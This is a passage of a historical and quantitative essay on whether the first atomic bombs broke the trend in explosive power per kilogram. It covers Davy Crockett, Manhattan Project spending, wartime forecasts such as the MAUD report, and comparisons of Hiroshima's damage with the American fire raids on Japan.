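Smyth adds that larger bombs release more energy per kilogram of fissile material. Because that material was extraordinarily hard to make, a small bomb would have been poor value. Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect a jump in explosive power per kilogram, but it leaves open whether there was any jump in explosive power per dollar.

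### The case of Davy Crockett

Grace concluded that "measly inexplosive nuclear weapons were basically out", but was unsure how much weaker the first ones could easily have been. A reader replied beneath the post that the conclusion was "not really true", and that nuclear explosions can be almost arbitrarily small. The reader mentioned a North Korean test so weak that outsiders could not tell whether it was a failed nuclear explosion or a large pile of ordinary explosives. Some nuclear weapons have also been deliberately made small, such as Davy Crockett, an American weapon of the 1960s that soldiers fired from a gun mounted on a jeep.

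A nuclear explosion requires a minimum amount of material, but there is no minimum to the energy it releases, so a bomb that fails can be weak. Frisch and Peierls warned in 1940 that a bomb might go off too early and be "far less powerful", though they thought designers could keep such failures to about one in a hundred. Smyth reports that scientists at Los Alamos took the danger seriously. Stray neutrons could start the chain reaction too soon and make the explosion so inefficient that it would be nearly useless. The scientists even considered the possibility that a dud would leave valuable material for the enemy to collect.

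Davy Crockett is weaker evidence than it looks. Its warhead weighed 51 pounds, or about 23 kilograms, and could explode with the force of 10 tons of TNT, according to Brookings' *The Davy Crockett*. That is only about one and a half times as much as Grand Slam, so in total energy it does belong among conventional weapons. By weight it is nowhere near them:

$$\frac{10{,}000 \text{ kg of TNT}}{23 \text{ kg}} \approx 430$$

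Atomic Archive's *Davy Crockett* gives the weight as 76 pounds, or about 34 kilograms, which reduces the ratio to about 290. Some accounts put the yield as high as 20 tons, which would double both ratios. Grand Slam weighed nearly 300 times as much as this weapon but released less energy.

Another reader made the same point in reply, saying that Grace's claim was about energy per kilogram and that on this measure Davy Crockett looks much more like other nuclear weapons than like TNT. Wellerstein quotes broader evidence for this from the weapon designer Theodore Taylor, who wrote in 1987 that the worst pure fission warheads had yielded about 0.0005 kilotons per kilogram, or 500 times as much as TNT, and the best about 200 times as much as the worst. However, armies do not buy warheads that are worse than ordinary shells, so these figures cannot show that worse ones are impossible.

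Even an accidental nuclear explosion can release far more energy than the same weight of chemical explosive. Goetz, writing for Warfare History Network, describes a safety test of a plutonium device weighing about 29 kilograms. The test was supposed to confirm that an accident would release less nuclear energy than four pounds of TNT. The device released as much energy as 55 tons of TNT, more than a thousand times the device's own weight.

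If the first nuclear weapon had been as weak as the Davy Crockett, the jump in 1945 would have equaled 4,500 to 4,900 years of progress instead of about 7,000, based on AI Impacts' trend of one doubling every 618 years.

This is close to what the bomb's builders expected for a time. In autumn 1944 the estimate for the first plutonium bomb was only 1,000 tons of TNT, and by the following April new calculations had raised hopes to about 5,000, according to the Department of Energy's *Final Bomb Design*. That same month the project's military head gave a range of 5,000 to 20,000 tons for each bomb in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945). They could not predict the yield to within a factor of several, but that uncertainty hardly mattered for the size of the jump.

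| If this had been the first nuclear weapon, in 1945 | Energy relative to the same weight of TNT | Years of progress at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fat Man as built, 21 kilotons | 4,500 | about 7,000 |
| Little Boy as built, 15 kilotons | 3,400 | about 6,700 |
| Fat Man at 5,000 tons, the hope of April 1945 | 1,100 | about 5,700 |
| Davy Crockett, warhead alone | 430 | about 4,900 |
| Davy Crockett at the heavier weight | 290 | about 4,500 |
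| Fat Man at 1,000 tons, the estimate of autumn 1944 | 220 | about 4,300 |

Cutting the yield to a twentieth removes only four or five doublings. For there to be no jump, Fat Man's yield would have had to be about eight tons of TNT.

### Would a weaker bomb have been easier?

The reply to the objection also raised the question of whether weak nuclear weapons would have been easier to make, which matters more than whether they can exist. If a small bomb is at least as hard to make as a big one, being possible in theory does not affect the order in which the weapons appear.

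Most of the evidence suggests that small weapons were harder to build than large ones. Production of Davy Crockett's warhead began in April 1961, according to Goetz, nearly sixteen years after Trinity and long after the first hydrogen bombs. Wellerstein found that radical reductions in weight generally made American weapons considerably less efficient. Apart from the small battlefield weapons, almost every later weapon has a higher yield per kilogram than the two bombs of 1945.

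The arithmetic of k also suggests why a deliberately weak explosion is hard to produce. With a k of 2, the last ten generations release about 99.9 percent of the energy, so getting ten tons instead of ten thousand means ending the reaction ten generations early, or roughly a tenth of a millionth of a second. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, reached a similar view on practical grounds. In his February 1944 *Memorandum On Test Of Implosion Gadget*, he judged that a device releasing thousands of tons would be "very much less difficult" to predict than one releasing a negligible amount.

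For a while, the Manhattan Project expected a weaker nuclear weapon to come first, which is some evidence that physics did not make a large jump unavoidable. In August 1944 Groves told the Army's chief of staff that "small implosion weapons" would be ready in the second quarter of 1945 if experiments went well, according to the Department of Energy. The more certain uranium bomb was to follow by 1 August. "Small" probably meant weak, since an estimate that autumn put the yield at 1,000 tons of TNT.

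The military's requirements also mattered. In May 1944 a directive required any bomb to have a yield equivalent to at least 1,000 tons of TNT, and the head of ordnance at Los Alamos pointed out that it would need changing if three 500-ton bombs could be ready as soon as one 10,000-ton bomb. The absence of weak early bombs was therefore partly a choice, but the choice was between yields of hundreds of tons and thousands. Nobody was planning a bomb that weighed five tonnes and was only as powerful as five tonnes of TNT. Even the 500-ton bomb would have been about a hundred times as powerful as its own weight in TNT. Its yield would also have been low because it used its fissile material inefficiently, not because it used less of it, which broadly fits Christiano's argument.

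### Bombers and power stations

Christiano's last point is that energy per kilogram matters unusually much in war. An aircraft can lift only a limited weight, so explosives with more energy per kilogram let the same aircraft deliver more energy on each flight.

By Grace's table, uranium holds more than three million times as much energy per kilogram as coal. Yet Christiano writes, without giving figures, that nuclear power does not seem to have been a major discontinuity in electricity generation. A power station stays where it is and coal arrives by train, so the owner cares about the cost of a unit of electricity, in which the weight of the fuel plays a small part. AI Impacts also distinguishes energy density from cost when it suggests that nuclear fuel might one day bring a dramatic jump in how densely people can store energy, though arguably not in how cheaply. Energy density matters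 more for submarines, because they have to carry their fuel. They also cannot easily get air, and nuclear reactors let them stay submerged for months.

The same physics produced an abrupt change in one industry and not in another, so physics alone cannot make a jump important. A jump's importance also depends on how closely energy per kilogram tracks what the user wants. For bombs the match is good but imperfect. Smyth notes that there were good reasons to expect a larger explosion to cause less destruction per unit of energy, so one bomb of 20,000 tons might achieve less than ten thousand bombs of two tons each.

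### Certain and merely likely

Of the four arguments, only the energy gap makes anything certain. Whoever built the first fission explosive, whenever they did it and whatever their budget, would have used a material with millions of times the energy of TNT per kilogram. A large jump was very nearly certain for the complete bomb too. To only match the best chemical explosives, dead weight and unsplit nuclei would together have had to cut the bomb's energy per kilogram to about one ten-millionth of what the material could release. An unlucky test could produce that result, but it is hard to see why anyone would put such a bomb into service without improving it first.

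The threshold and the cost argument make a strong first usable weapon likely, but not certain, because they depend on facts that could have been different, such as how hard small bombs were to build and what generals would accept. Physics would have allowed a 500-ton bomb in the spring of 1945, followed by a 20,000-ton bomb that autumn. There would then have been two jumps instead of one, and the first would still have equaled more than 3,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. A leap in energy per kilogram would probably also be a leap in military power, but this depends more on aircraft, targets and costs than on nuclear physics.

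The energy in the nucleus did not by itself guarantee a bomb. If each fission had released fewer than one neutron on average, a chain reaction could not have sustained itself, and the energy would have stayed in the nucleus, as tritium's does for years. Nuclear energy also doesn't explain why the first weapon came less than seven years after the discovery of fission. Wartime haste is the obvious alternative explanation for that speed.

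## How much did foresight, money and war contribute?

According to Ord, the United States spent $1.83 billion on the atomic bomb, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices, between the discovery of fission and the end of August 1945. It spent nearly all of this in the last three years. In the three years before that, it spent about $15 million, less than a hundredth as much. Spending and explosive power therefore rose sharply together, and a sceptic could reasonably suspect that the money caused the jump.

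Under AI Impacts' formula, delaying the bomb reduces the discontinuity only by the length of the delay. If a slower peacetime programme had produced the same Fat Man in 1965, and chemical explosives had not improved in the meantime, the discontinuity would have been about 6,950 years instead of 6,970. A delay of a century would still have left about 6,870. Effort can therefore explain the size of the jump only if it made the first bomb better as well as earlier.

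### Two factories for the same job

At its peak in 1944 the programme took about 0.4 percent of American GDP. That June it employed about 125,000 people, or one in every five hundred American workers. Conditions were bad and many people left, so about 500,000 worked on it in total. The programme's cost was still small by wartime standards, equal to nine days of American war spending, or about two thirds of what the country spent on ordinary bombs, mines and grenades.

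About 60 percent of the money went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where huge plants separated uranium-235 from the far more common uranium-238. The two are chemically identical, so the plants had to use their difference in weight, which is about one percent. One plant pumped a uranium gas through very fine barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Another bent beams of uranium with magnets, which deflect the lighter atoms more sharply. Each of these two plants cost about a quarter of the total budget. The plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, took another 20 percent, and the Los Alamos laboratory took 4 percent.

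The Americans paid for both methods because nobody knew which would work in time. They gave up on a third, the centrifuge, which Ord rates as about 50 times more efficient than the others. Small teams got it working after the war. A government willing to wait could probably have got its uranium for much less. A good part of the $1.83 billion was spent on getting it sooner and on having a backup if one method failed.

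Scientific work took about 8 percent of the project's money, and construction took two thirds. In *Nylon and Bombs* (2007), the historian Pap Ndiaye uses the industrial side of the project to argue for continuity. He follows the chemical engineers of DuPont, which brought nylon to market in the late 1930s and then built the Hanford works. They treated plutonium much as they had treated nylon, as a laboratory product to be scaled up to mass production, and some of the same people worked on both. From inside DuPont, the bomb looked like a further step in the growth of American industry.

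This explains a lot about how the United States could build so fast, but much less about the size of the jump, because familiar methods can produce something very different from its predecessors. The scaling up was not routine either. In 1942 chemists had purified only about two micrograms of plutonium, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Chadwick, 2021). Three years later Fat Man used about six kilograms, three billion times as much.

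### Grace's puzzle

Grace finds the timing odd. If physics fixed the size of the jump, the money did not cause it, yet a thousand years of slow progress ended just as a government spent about one percent of a year's GDP on a new explosive. (The 2015 post gives the spending as $19 billion, a misprint for $1.9 billion.) Grace offers several explanations but is not fully satisfied with any.

One possible explanation is that nuclear weapons come only in large sizes. A shopper who can buy toothpaste only by the bucket will probably buy the bucket, though it would be a bad deal if the shop also sold small tubes. Similarly, there was no smaller version of the bomb to buy, so the choice was between a vast programme and none. Grace doubts this explanation because a buyer facing one enormous price would save up first, whereas the Americans started almost as soon as they realised a bomb was feasible.

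The early budgets ease that doubt a little. The US government's first grant, in the autumn of 1939, was $6,000 for uranium and graphite, according to Nagamiya (2026), in *The Atomic Bomb*. In June 1941 the head of the uranium committee wanted $583,000 for six months of research and got $241,000, according to *Piles of piles* (2020). These sums paid for measurements, and the large budgets came only after the British MAUD committee had reported that a bomb would work. A cautious investor would behave in much the same way, paying a little to find out whether a project could work before funding it in full.

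The war may also have contributed to the jump, since it made every weapon more valuable and so made a bomb more likely to be worth its price as soon as anyone could build one. But war also makes the best weapons more attractive relative to cheap, mediocre ones, so the Americans might have gone straight for a powerful bomb even if weak ones had been available. In that case, the bucket would explain less of the jump.

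Grace's third suggestion is that nuclear weapons were inherently more cost-effective than ordinary ones, but the Americans paid so much extra for speed that the bombs they built were only about as cost-effective. The duplicate plants at Oak Ridge fit this well, as does Grace's observation that other countries' later programmes were much cheaper. Grace also thinks it would explain why the project cost about as much as America could barely afford, but Ord's comparison of the cost with nine days of war spending casts doubt on whether it was that hard to afford. The country could have paid for several Manhattan Projects, though it could not easily have found enough physicists for them.

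The remaining coincidence is that fission was discovered just before the largest war in history. Grace sees no link between the two. They are partly linked, though not in their timing, because the governments that started the war in Europe had already driven out many of the physicists who understood fission. Szilard, Frisch and Peierls were refugees, and Fermi left Italy in 1938 after new race laws threatened his Jewish wife. They ended up in Britain and the United States, where several of them pressed for a bomb because they feared Germany would build one first.

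### Little Boy and the first laser

The best argument that effort improved the first bomb comes from Korzekwa's *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022). Korzekwa thinks the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first aircraft to cross it non-stop crash-landed in Ireland. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't make enough to save the first patient. Inventors who want to show that something can be done sacrifice everything else, and they learn from the bad version how to build a good one.

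Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception Korzekwa knows of. The Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly, in secret, and with very scarce material, so its scientists solved many practical problems before they had tested the basic principle. Without those pressures, they would probably have built at least one test device that was useless as a weapon. This is Korzekwa's impression, based on technologies that AI Impacts noticed because they looked like jumps. Korzekwa estimates about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the post's four patterns is mostly wrong.

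A reader disagreed strongly in the comments, arguing that making the fissile material was the hardest part and that a weaker test device would have saved nothing, since every nuclear explosion needs a critical mass. The reply was that the poor first version would have been bulky rather than weak. For example, Los Alamos had calculated that a gun-type plutonium bomb would be too long to fit in an aircraft.

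The reader then pointed to Little Boy as a simple gun with hardly any moving parts, heavy and wasteful, that still outclassed every conventional bomb. The record supports this description of a crude prototype that destroyed a city. Little Boy wasted nearly all of its uranium, and the Americans had too little to spare for a test of the design, as Nagamiya explains. Korzekwa called the reader's point fair but added that Little Boy contained something like a billion dollars' worth of uranium, which gave its designers a strong reason to avoid trial and error.

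Korzekwa estimates that the physical advantage of lasers over other light sources, in intensity and in coherence (how well the light waves keep in step), is at least as large as the advantage of nuclear weapons over conventional explosives. The first useful laser was also about as simple as Little Boy. Yet the first laser of all, in 1960, couldn't make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. Another attempt cost little, so nobody needed the first laser to be good. The reader was not persuaded, objecting that what counts as the "first" of anything is often arbitrary (the first steam engine could be Newcomen's or a toy from antiquity) and that someone who looks hard enough can always find a measure that improved smoothly.

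Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different things. Without wartime pressure, physicists might have built, for example, a 100-tonne device with the yield of Little Boy. No aircraft could have carried it, but it would still have released 150 times as much energy as its own weight of TNT, which is about 3,900 years of progress on AI Impacts' trend. Wartime urgency probably explains why the first bomb was a usable weapon, but it accounts for at most a few of the eleven doublings in energy per kilogram.

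Fermi's pile in Chicago could also be called the useless first version. It sustained a chain reaction in December 1942, but it contained about 42 tonnes of uranium and 330 tonnes of graphite and had no use as a weapon.

### The weak bomb that theory ruled out

At least one design for a nuclear bomb was no better than TNT, and foresight helped prevent it from being built. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily than fast ones, so the obvious way to make a bomb was to mix uranium with something like water, which slows neutrons down. In the technical half of their 1940 memorandum (reproduced in Ptak 2008), Frisch and Peierls explained why this would fail.

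Counted in time instead of generations, the number of neutrons grows as

$$N(t) = N_0\, e^{t/\tau}$$

where τ is the time the reaction takes to multiply by about 2.7. With slow neutrons τ is at least a ten-thousandth of a second. The uranium heats up, bursts its container and expands within about that time, and the neutrons then escape. The bomb would release only a few times the energy needed to break the container, roughly what ordinary high explosive releases. With fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235, Frisch and Peierls put τ at about four billionths of a second, some 25,000 times shorter. The reaction could then get through a good part of the uranium before the bomb blew itself apart.

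According to Ord, the American programme did not consider a fast-neutron uranium bomb for two years, until the British told the Americans about it, and the German programme may never have considered one. It is hard to believe that anyone would have paid for enrichment plants like those at Oak Ridge without first calculating whether such a bomb would work. But a country that learned only by building and testing could have made a weak nuclear explosive, and progress in explosives might then have looked a little more like progress in other technologies.

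### Forecasts from 1914 to 1940

The oldest well-known forecast is H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which airmen drop "atomic bombs" on cities. Wells drew on the new science of radioactivity and guessed that a scientist would learn in 1933 to release the energy of the atom. Unlike real atomic bombs, his went on exploding for weeks. He was right that atoms held enormous energy and that people would use it in war, but he had no mechanism from which anyone could calculate a yield.

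Szilard, who had read the novel, thought of a mechanism, the neutron chain reaction, in London in 1933. He filed a patent in 1934 and arranged for the British Navy to keep it secret. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea independently that year. Nobody yet knew of a nucleus that would sustain such a chain. After news of fission spread in January 1939, Fermi, Oppenheimer and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie all saw the possibility within about a week. By 29 April the *New York Times* had reported that fission might cause huge explosions.

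In 1939, experts doubted that anyone could build an atomic bomb. Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot-Curie, estimated that May that a chain reaction would need 44 tons of uranium, or 13 tons inside a neutron reflector. Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the nucleus, said that building a bomb would mean turning the United States into one huge factory. Then, in Birmingham in February 1940, Frisch thought of using only uranium-235, and the estimate fell to 600 grams. He and Peierls looked at each other and froze, according to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020). Their reaction is the best candidate for a moment when the atomic bomb surprised informed people.

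They were surprised partly because they had made a mistake. James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron and a member of the MAUD committee, soon saw that their estimate must be too low, because an American team had already measured a much smaller chance of fission. In 1941 the MAUD committee gave a range of 9 to 43 kilograms, against a true value of 46. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) gave a range of 2 to 100 kilograms. When Los Alamos opened in 1943, the estimate was about 60 kilograms. These later forecasts were fairly good, though Mark Chadwick attributes this partly to luck, because errors in two of the measured quantities cancelled out.

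The mistake may have been useful, because the British government might have been less interested if Frisch and Peierls had announced in 1940 that a bomb needed 46 kilograms of a substance nobody had isolated in quantity. Ord makes a similar point about plutonium. If the Americans had known early on that plutonium could not work in a simple gun-type bomb, they might have abandoned it and never built the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki.

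### The MAUD report against the outcome

The MAUD committee approved its report in July 1941, four years before Trinity. According to the text published by the Nuclear Museum, its members had begun "with more skepticism than belief", but they now thought it practicable to build a bomb containing about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235. The report estimated that the bomb's "destructive effect" would equal that of 1,800 tons of TNT. Ord's figure of 3.6 kilotons may instead count all the energy released, and a letter from spring 1941 supports that reading.

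In May 1941 James Chadwick had asked Geoffrey Taylor, an expert on explosions, how strong the blast would be. Taylor replied that a 10-kilogram bomb would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of TNT, but that its blast would match only 300 to 500 tons, because the rest of the energy would remain as hot air. According to Brown's *The blast from an Atomic Bomb*, the committee based its damage estimate on Taylor's conclusions. If half the energy does damage, the report's figure and Ord's agree. Little Boy's 15 kilotons measures energy, so the fair comparison is with 3.6 kilotons, which means the committee's estimate was too low by a factor of about four rather than eight.

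| Forecast | Uranium in the bomb | Energy, in TNT | Energy per kilogram of uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | 4.7 kg | 10 kilotons | 2,000 tons |
| Taylor, May 1941 | 10 kg | 1 kiloton | 100 tons |
| MAUD committee, July 1941 | 11 kg | 3.6 kilotons | 320 tons |
| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | no single figure | no single figure | 300 tons |
| Little Boy, August 1945 | 64 kg | 15 kilotons | 230 tons |

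Lestone and Rosen (2021), in *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas*, note that the 10 kilotons in Frisch and Peierls's technical memorandum is within a factor of about two of the yields of both wartime bombs. The forecast was less accurate than this suggests. Frisch and Peierls overestimated the energy from each kilogram of uranium by a factor of nearly nine, and came close on the total only because they also expected the bomb to contain far less uranium than it did. The lower figure of 1,000 tons of dynamite comes from their non-technical memorandum for officials.

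The forecasts of late 1941 hold up better. The MAUD committee thought the gun that fired the uranium together would weigh no more than a ton. It expected the bomb to release as much energy as 3,600 tons of TNT, so a bomb weighing just over a ton would release about 3,600 times as much energy as its own weight of TNT. The figure for Little Boy was about 3,400. The committee was almost exactly right about energy per unit of weight, the measure that shows a jump of thousands of years, because the real bomb was about four times as heavy as expected and released about four times as much energy.

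The report badly underestimated the cost. It proposed a £5 million ($20 million) plant that would produce a kilogram of uranium-235 a day. By the end of the war the American plants were producing about that much, enough for one Little Boy every two months, but they had cost at least $870 million, more than forty times the estimate. The committee also expected this output to supply three bombs a month (Ord's summary has ten a year), but in practice each bomb took about six times as much uranium as planned. The committee expected the material for the first bomb to be ready by the end of 1943, about a year and a half before it was.

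The committee also did not foresee how the Americans would build the bomb. It dismissed the electromagnetic method, thermal diffusion and plutonium, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, but the Americans used all three.

### Breaking a trend and surprising the experts

A result can break sharply from a trend without surprising the people who know most about it. Someone in 1941 who extended the record of chemical explosives would have expected a factor of about 1.8 in 1945, which was about 2,000 times too low for Little Boy, while a reader of the MAUD report would have been nearly right. Informed people were also fairly sure that a bomb would work. James Chadwick told American visitors in October 1941 that, given pure uranium-235, the chance of an explosion was 99 percent. The American academy's committee called the prediction "as sure as any untried prediction based upon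 theory and experiment can be".

But very few people were informed. The MAUD report was secret, and even the American scientists who could have used it most did not see it at first. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, put it in his safe, and they learned what it said only after the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to ask why nobody had replied. For almost everyone else, including nearly all of the 500,000 people who worked on the bomb, the bombings of August 1945 were a break from both the trend and what they had expected. Even those who knew were unsure of the details, and Korzekwa notes that some of the project's scientists expected the first device to fail altogether.

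The forecasts were good because they came from measurements of the nucleus, which no record of past explosives could have supplied. They became possible only after fission was discovered in December 1938, although Fermi's group in Rome had split uranium in 1934 without realising it, thinking they had made new, heavier elements. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but she offered no proof and few people took notice. If someone had checked her suggestion, physicists could have begun estimating critical masses about four years earlier, while Europe was still at peace.

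## Did one atomic bomb do more damage than a fire raid?

On the night of 9 March 1945, 279 American B-29 bombers burned down 15.8 square miles of Tokyo. Five months later, a single atomic bomb destroyed 4.7 square miles of Hiroshima, less than a third as much. The two attacks killed broadly similar numbers of people. These results alone do not reveal that the explosive at Hiroshima was thousands of times more powerful per kilogram than anything dropped on Tokyo.

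But one bomber carrying an atomic bomb did damage that would have taken hundreds of bombers in a fire raid, and it killed a far larger share of the people living in the districts it hit.

### Area, deaths and death rates

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the official American study of wartime bombing, examined Hiroshima and Nagasaki soon after the war. Its chapter *How the Atomic Bomb Works* compares the atomic attacks with the Tokyo raid and with the average of 93 raids on Japanese cities.

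| | Hiroshima | Nagasaki | Tokyo, 9–10 March | Average of 93 raids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 1 | 1 | 279 | 173 |
| Bomb load | one atomic bomb | one atomic bomb | 1,667 tons | 1,129 tons |
| Area destroyed, in square miles | 4.7 | 1.8 | 15.8 | 1.8 |
| Deaths, including people never found | 70,000–80,000 | 35,000–40,000 | 83,600 | 1,850 |
| Residents per square mile | 35,000 | 65,000 | 130,000 | unknown |
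| Deaths per square mile destroyed | 15,000 | 20,000 | 5,300 | 1,000 |

The bombing of Tokyo took two and a half hours, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Why is the experience of Hiroshima and Nagasaki so unique?* Each atomic attack was a single explosion, though the fires at Hiroshima burned for hours.

The atomic bomb at Nagasaki destroyed as much ground as the average conventional raid, which used 173 bombers, but it killed about twenty times as many people. That average probably includes the raid on Tokyo, which would raise it well above the death toll of most raids. If Tokyo is included, the other 92 raids killed fewer than a thousand people each on average.

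The death tolls are much less certain than the areas. Estimates for the atomic bombs differ by a factor of about two, according to Wellerstein's *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (2020). An extract from Wellerstein's work on the history site Bunk traces the low estimates (around 70,000 for Hiroshima and 40,000 for Nagasaki) to the 1940s and the high ones (around 140,000 and 70,000) to a new estimate made in 1977. Most estimates for Tokyo lie between 80,000 and 100,000. *American Fire Bombing and Atomic Bombing of Japan in History and Memory* (2016) suggests 200,000 is more likely, given the crowding, the wind and the survivors' accounts, but offers no new count. Either Tokyo or Hiroshima could therefore have been the deadlier attack. Ord ranks the atomic bombings as probably the second and third most devastating raids of the war, but adds that Hiroshima may have had the highest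 death toll in the end.

Total deaths are a poor comparison of the weapons because far more people lived in the burned part of Tokyo than in the destroyed parts of Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The British Mission to Japan, which studied the effects of both atomic bombs, noted that the number of dead depends on how many people were present, so analysts usually compare bombs by a casualty rate that allows for this. Dividing the Survey's deaths per square mile by its residents per square mile gives a rough rate. By this measure, the attacks killed about 43 percent of the residents of the destroyed area at Hiroshima, 31 percent at Nagasaki and 4 percent at Tokyo. The atomic shares are probably somewhat too high, since some of the dead were outside the destroyed area. But even a toll of 200,000 would raise Tokyo's share only to about 10 percent.

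### The Survey's 210 bombers

The Survey also estimated how many ordinary bombs would have matched each atomic attack. Matching the physical damage at Hiroshima would have taken 1,600 tons of bombs, a quarter of them high explosive and the rest incendiary. Matching the casualties would have taken another 500 tons of fragmentation bombs, which scatter metal splinters. At ten tons per aircraft, the total load would have filled 210 B-29s. The equivalent for Nagasaki was 120 B-29s, but hills had shielded much of the city, and the same bomb would have matched 270 over a larger, open target. The Survey's summary report gives slightly higher figures, 220 for Hiroshima and 125 for Nagasaki.

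These estimates assume daylight, good weather and hardly any opposition. They also assume heavier bomb loads than those of the aircraft that firebombed Tokyo, which carried about six tons each. At six tons per aircraft, delivering 2,100 tons would have taken 350 aircraft.

Actual raids give a wider range. At the Tokyo raid's rate of destruction per bomber, about 80 bombers could have destroyed as much ground as the Hiroshima bomb. At the average rate, it would have taken about 450. Fire was unpredictable, and two days after the Tokyo raid, an attack of similar size on Nagoya destroyed only two square miles.

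The casualty estimate is harder to believe. It implies that 210 bombers could have killed 70,000 to 80,000 people, but the average raid used 173 bombers and killed 1,850. At that rate, matching the deaths at Hiroshima would have taken about forty raids and 7,000 flights. Fragmentation bombs might have come closer if they had caught people outdoors without warning, as the atomic bomb did, but the approach of two hundred bombers would have alerted them.

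### Fifteen thousand tons in one place

Little Boy released as much energy as 15,000 tons of TNT, yet the Survey thought 1,600 tons of ordinary bombs could have done the same physical damage. Part of the reason is geometry. A blast wave weakens as its energy spreads through a growing volume of air. To produce the same pressure at twice the distance, an explosion has to fill eight times the volume, so it needs about eight times the energy. The blast radius R therefore grows roughly with the cube root of the yield W. A city is flat, so the damage depends on the area A, which grows with the square of the radius:

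$$R \propto W^{1/3} \qquad\text{and}\qquad A \propto R^2 \propto W^{2/3}$$

For a yield of 15,000 tons, compared with one ton, this gives

$$15{,}000^{2/3} \approx 24.7^2 \approx 600$$

One explosion of 15,000 tons thus covers about as much ground as 600 explosions of one ton, if the small ones are spaced so they don't overlap. The same energy split into 15,000 one-ton explosions would cover about 25 times as much.

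The two atomic bombs fit this rule well. Fat Man had about 1.4 times the yield of Little Boy, so it should have damaged about 1.25 times the area. Blast severely damaged wooden houses over 6 square miles at Hiroshima and 7.5 at Nagasaki, a ratio of exactly 1.25. Such a close match is partly luck. For most other kinds of building, the ratio was between about 1 and 1.35. It was far higher for reinforced concrete buildings, which varied greatly in strength.

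The rule is less accurate for comparing atomic bombs with ordinary ones. At Nagasaki, Fat Man's blast did structural damage to brick buildings out to an average of 6,000 feet, while a one-ton bomb does comparable damage out to 110 feet. Fat Man therefore damaged as large an area as about 3,000 one-ton bombs would, whereas the rule predicts about 760. The rule is based only on peak pressure, but a large explosion also sustains the pressure for longer. The blast from ordinary bombs was so brief that it tended to punch holes in walls, while the atomic blast pushed whole buildings over. The height of the explosion probably also helped, because less of the energy went into pulverising the centre. Even a 100-pound bomb on the ground produces a higher pressure within 18 feet than the atomic bombs did anywhere in either city.

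Fat Man released the energy of 21,000 tons of TNT but did as much damage as between 760 and 3,000 one-ton bombs, so its energy overstates its damage by a factor of 7 to 28. Correcting for this in AI Impacts' calculation removes three to five of the eleven doublings and shrinks the jump from about 7,000 years of progress to between 4,000 and 5,200.

This correction applies to blast, but by 1945 the Americans were destroying Japanese cities mainly with fire. The tonnage of bombs dropped in the Tokyo raid was a ninth of Little Boy's yield in tons of TNT, yet the raid destroyed more than three times the area, or about thirty times as much per ton. Incendiaries can do this because they only start the fire, and the burning city supplies most of the energy. Japanese houses were mostly wooden, and at Tokyo a 28-mile-per-hour wind drove the flames across the city. Burning buildings also added to the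 atomic bomb's damage at Hiroshima, where hundreds of fires, many from overturned charcoal stoves, merged into a firestorm.

The switch to massed fire raids was recent. Until March 1945 the B-29s had bombed mostly aircraft factories from about 30,000 feet, and less than a tenth of their bombs hit the target area. On 9 March they attacked at night with incendiaries from about 7,000 feet, and within ten days they had burned 31 square miles of four cities. The largest jump in the area of Japanese city destroyed each month therefore came in March, when the tactics changed. The two atomic bombs added only 6.5 square miles in August.

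### Wilson's ranking

The independent scholar Ward Wilson makes the strongest case that Hiroshima was not exceptional. In *The Winning Weapon?* (2007), he points out that American bombers attacked 66 other Japanese cities that summer, on average one every other day. Planners were running out of targets and had moved on to places with as few as 30,000 people. In the three weeks before Hiroshima, bombers attacked 25 cities, eight of which suffered greater damage than Hiroshima did.

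Wilson (2013), in *Rethinking Nuclear Weapons*, ranks Hiroshima among the 68 Japanese cities bombed in the summer of 1945. It comes second in deaths (behind Tokyo), sixth in square miles destroyed, and seventeenth in the share of the city destroyed. Another article by Wilson, excerpted on the blog Isegoria, follows the news as a Japanese minister would have received it. Reports on 17 July described attacks on four cities, one of them about 90 percent burned. On 2 August the minister would have learned that Toyama was 99.5 percent destroyed. Four days later came a report of heavy damage at Hiroshima from a new type of bomb. Wilson uses this evidence to question whether the bomb made Japan surrender, but this section uses the ranking only to compare damage.

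The claim is convincing if damage is measured by area. The share of a city destroyed is a weaker measure, because the same burned area is a larger share of a smaller city. A reader of the blog noted that the 99.5 percent of Toyama that was destroyed came to 1.87 square miles, about two fifths of the area that burned at Hiroshima.

Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps between places. Hiroshima ranked second out of 68, but it had about forty times as many deaths as the average raid. Wilson grants that none of the 25 cities had as many casualties. By the Survey's count, air attacks killed about 330,000 Japanese civilians, including those killed by the atomic bombs. The two atomic bombs accounted for roughly a third of these deaths and about 4 percent of the area destroyed.

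Wilson overstates the explosive power of a conventional raid by a factor of two. He writes that 500 bombers carrying 8,000 to 10,000 pounds of bombs each could deliver 4 to 5 kilotons, which would make the Hiroshima bomb only three to four times as powerful as a typical raid. But 500 such loads weigh 4 to 5 million pounds, or 2 to 2.5 kilotons, so the bomb was six to eight times as powerful as such a raid. The average raid also used far fewer than 500 aircraft and dropped 1,129 tons of bombs, about a fourteenth of the 16 kilotons that Wilson uses for Hiroshima. His point that one large explosion wastes much of its force at the centre is sounder, and is the idea behind the two-thirds rule.

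### The Hiroshima bomb over Tokyo

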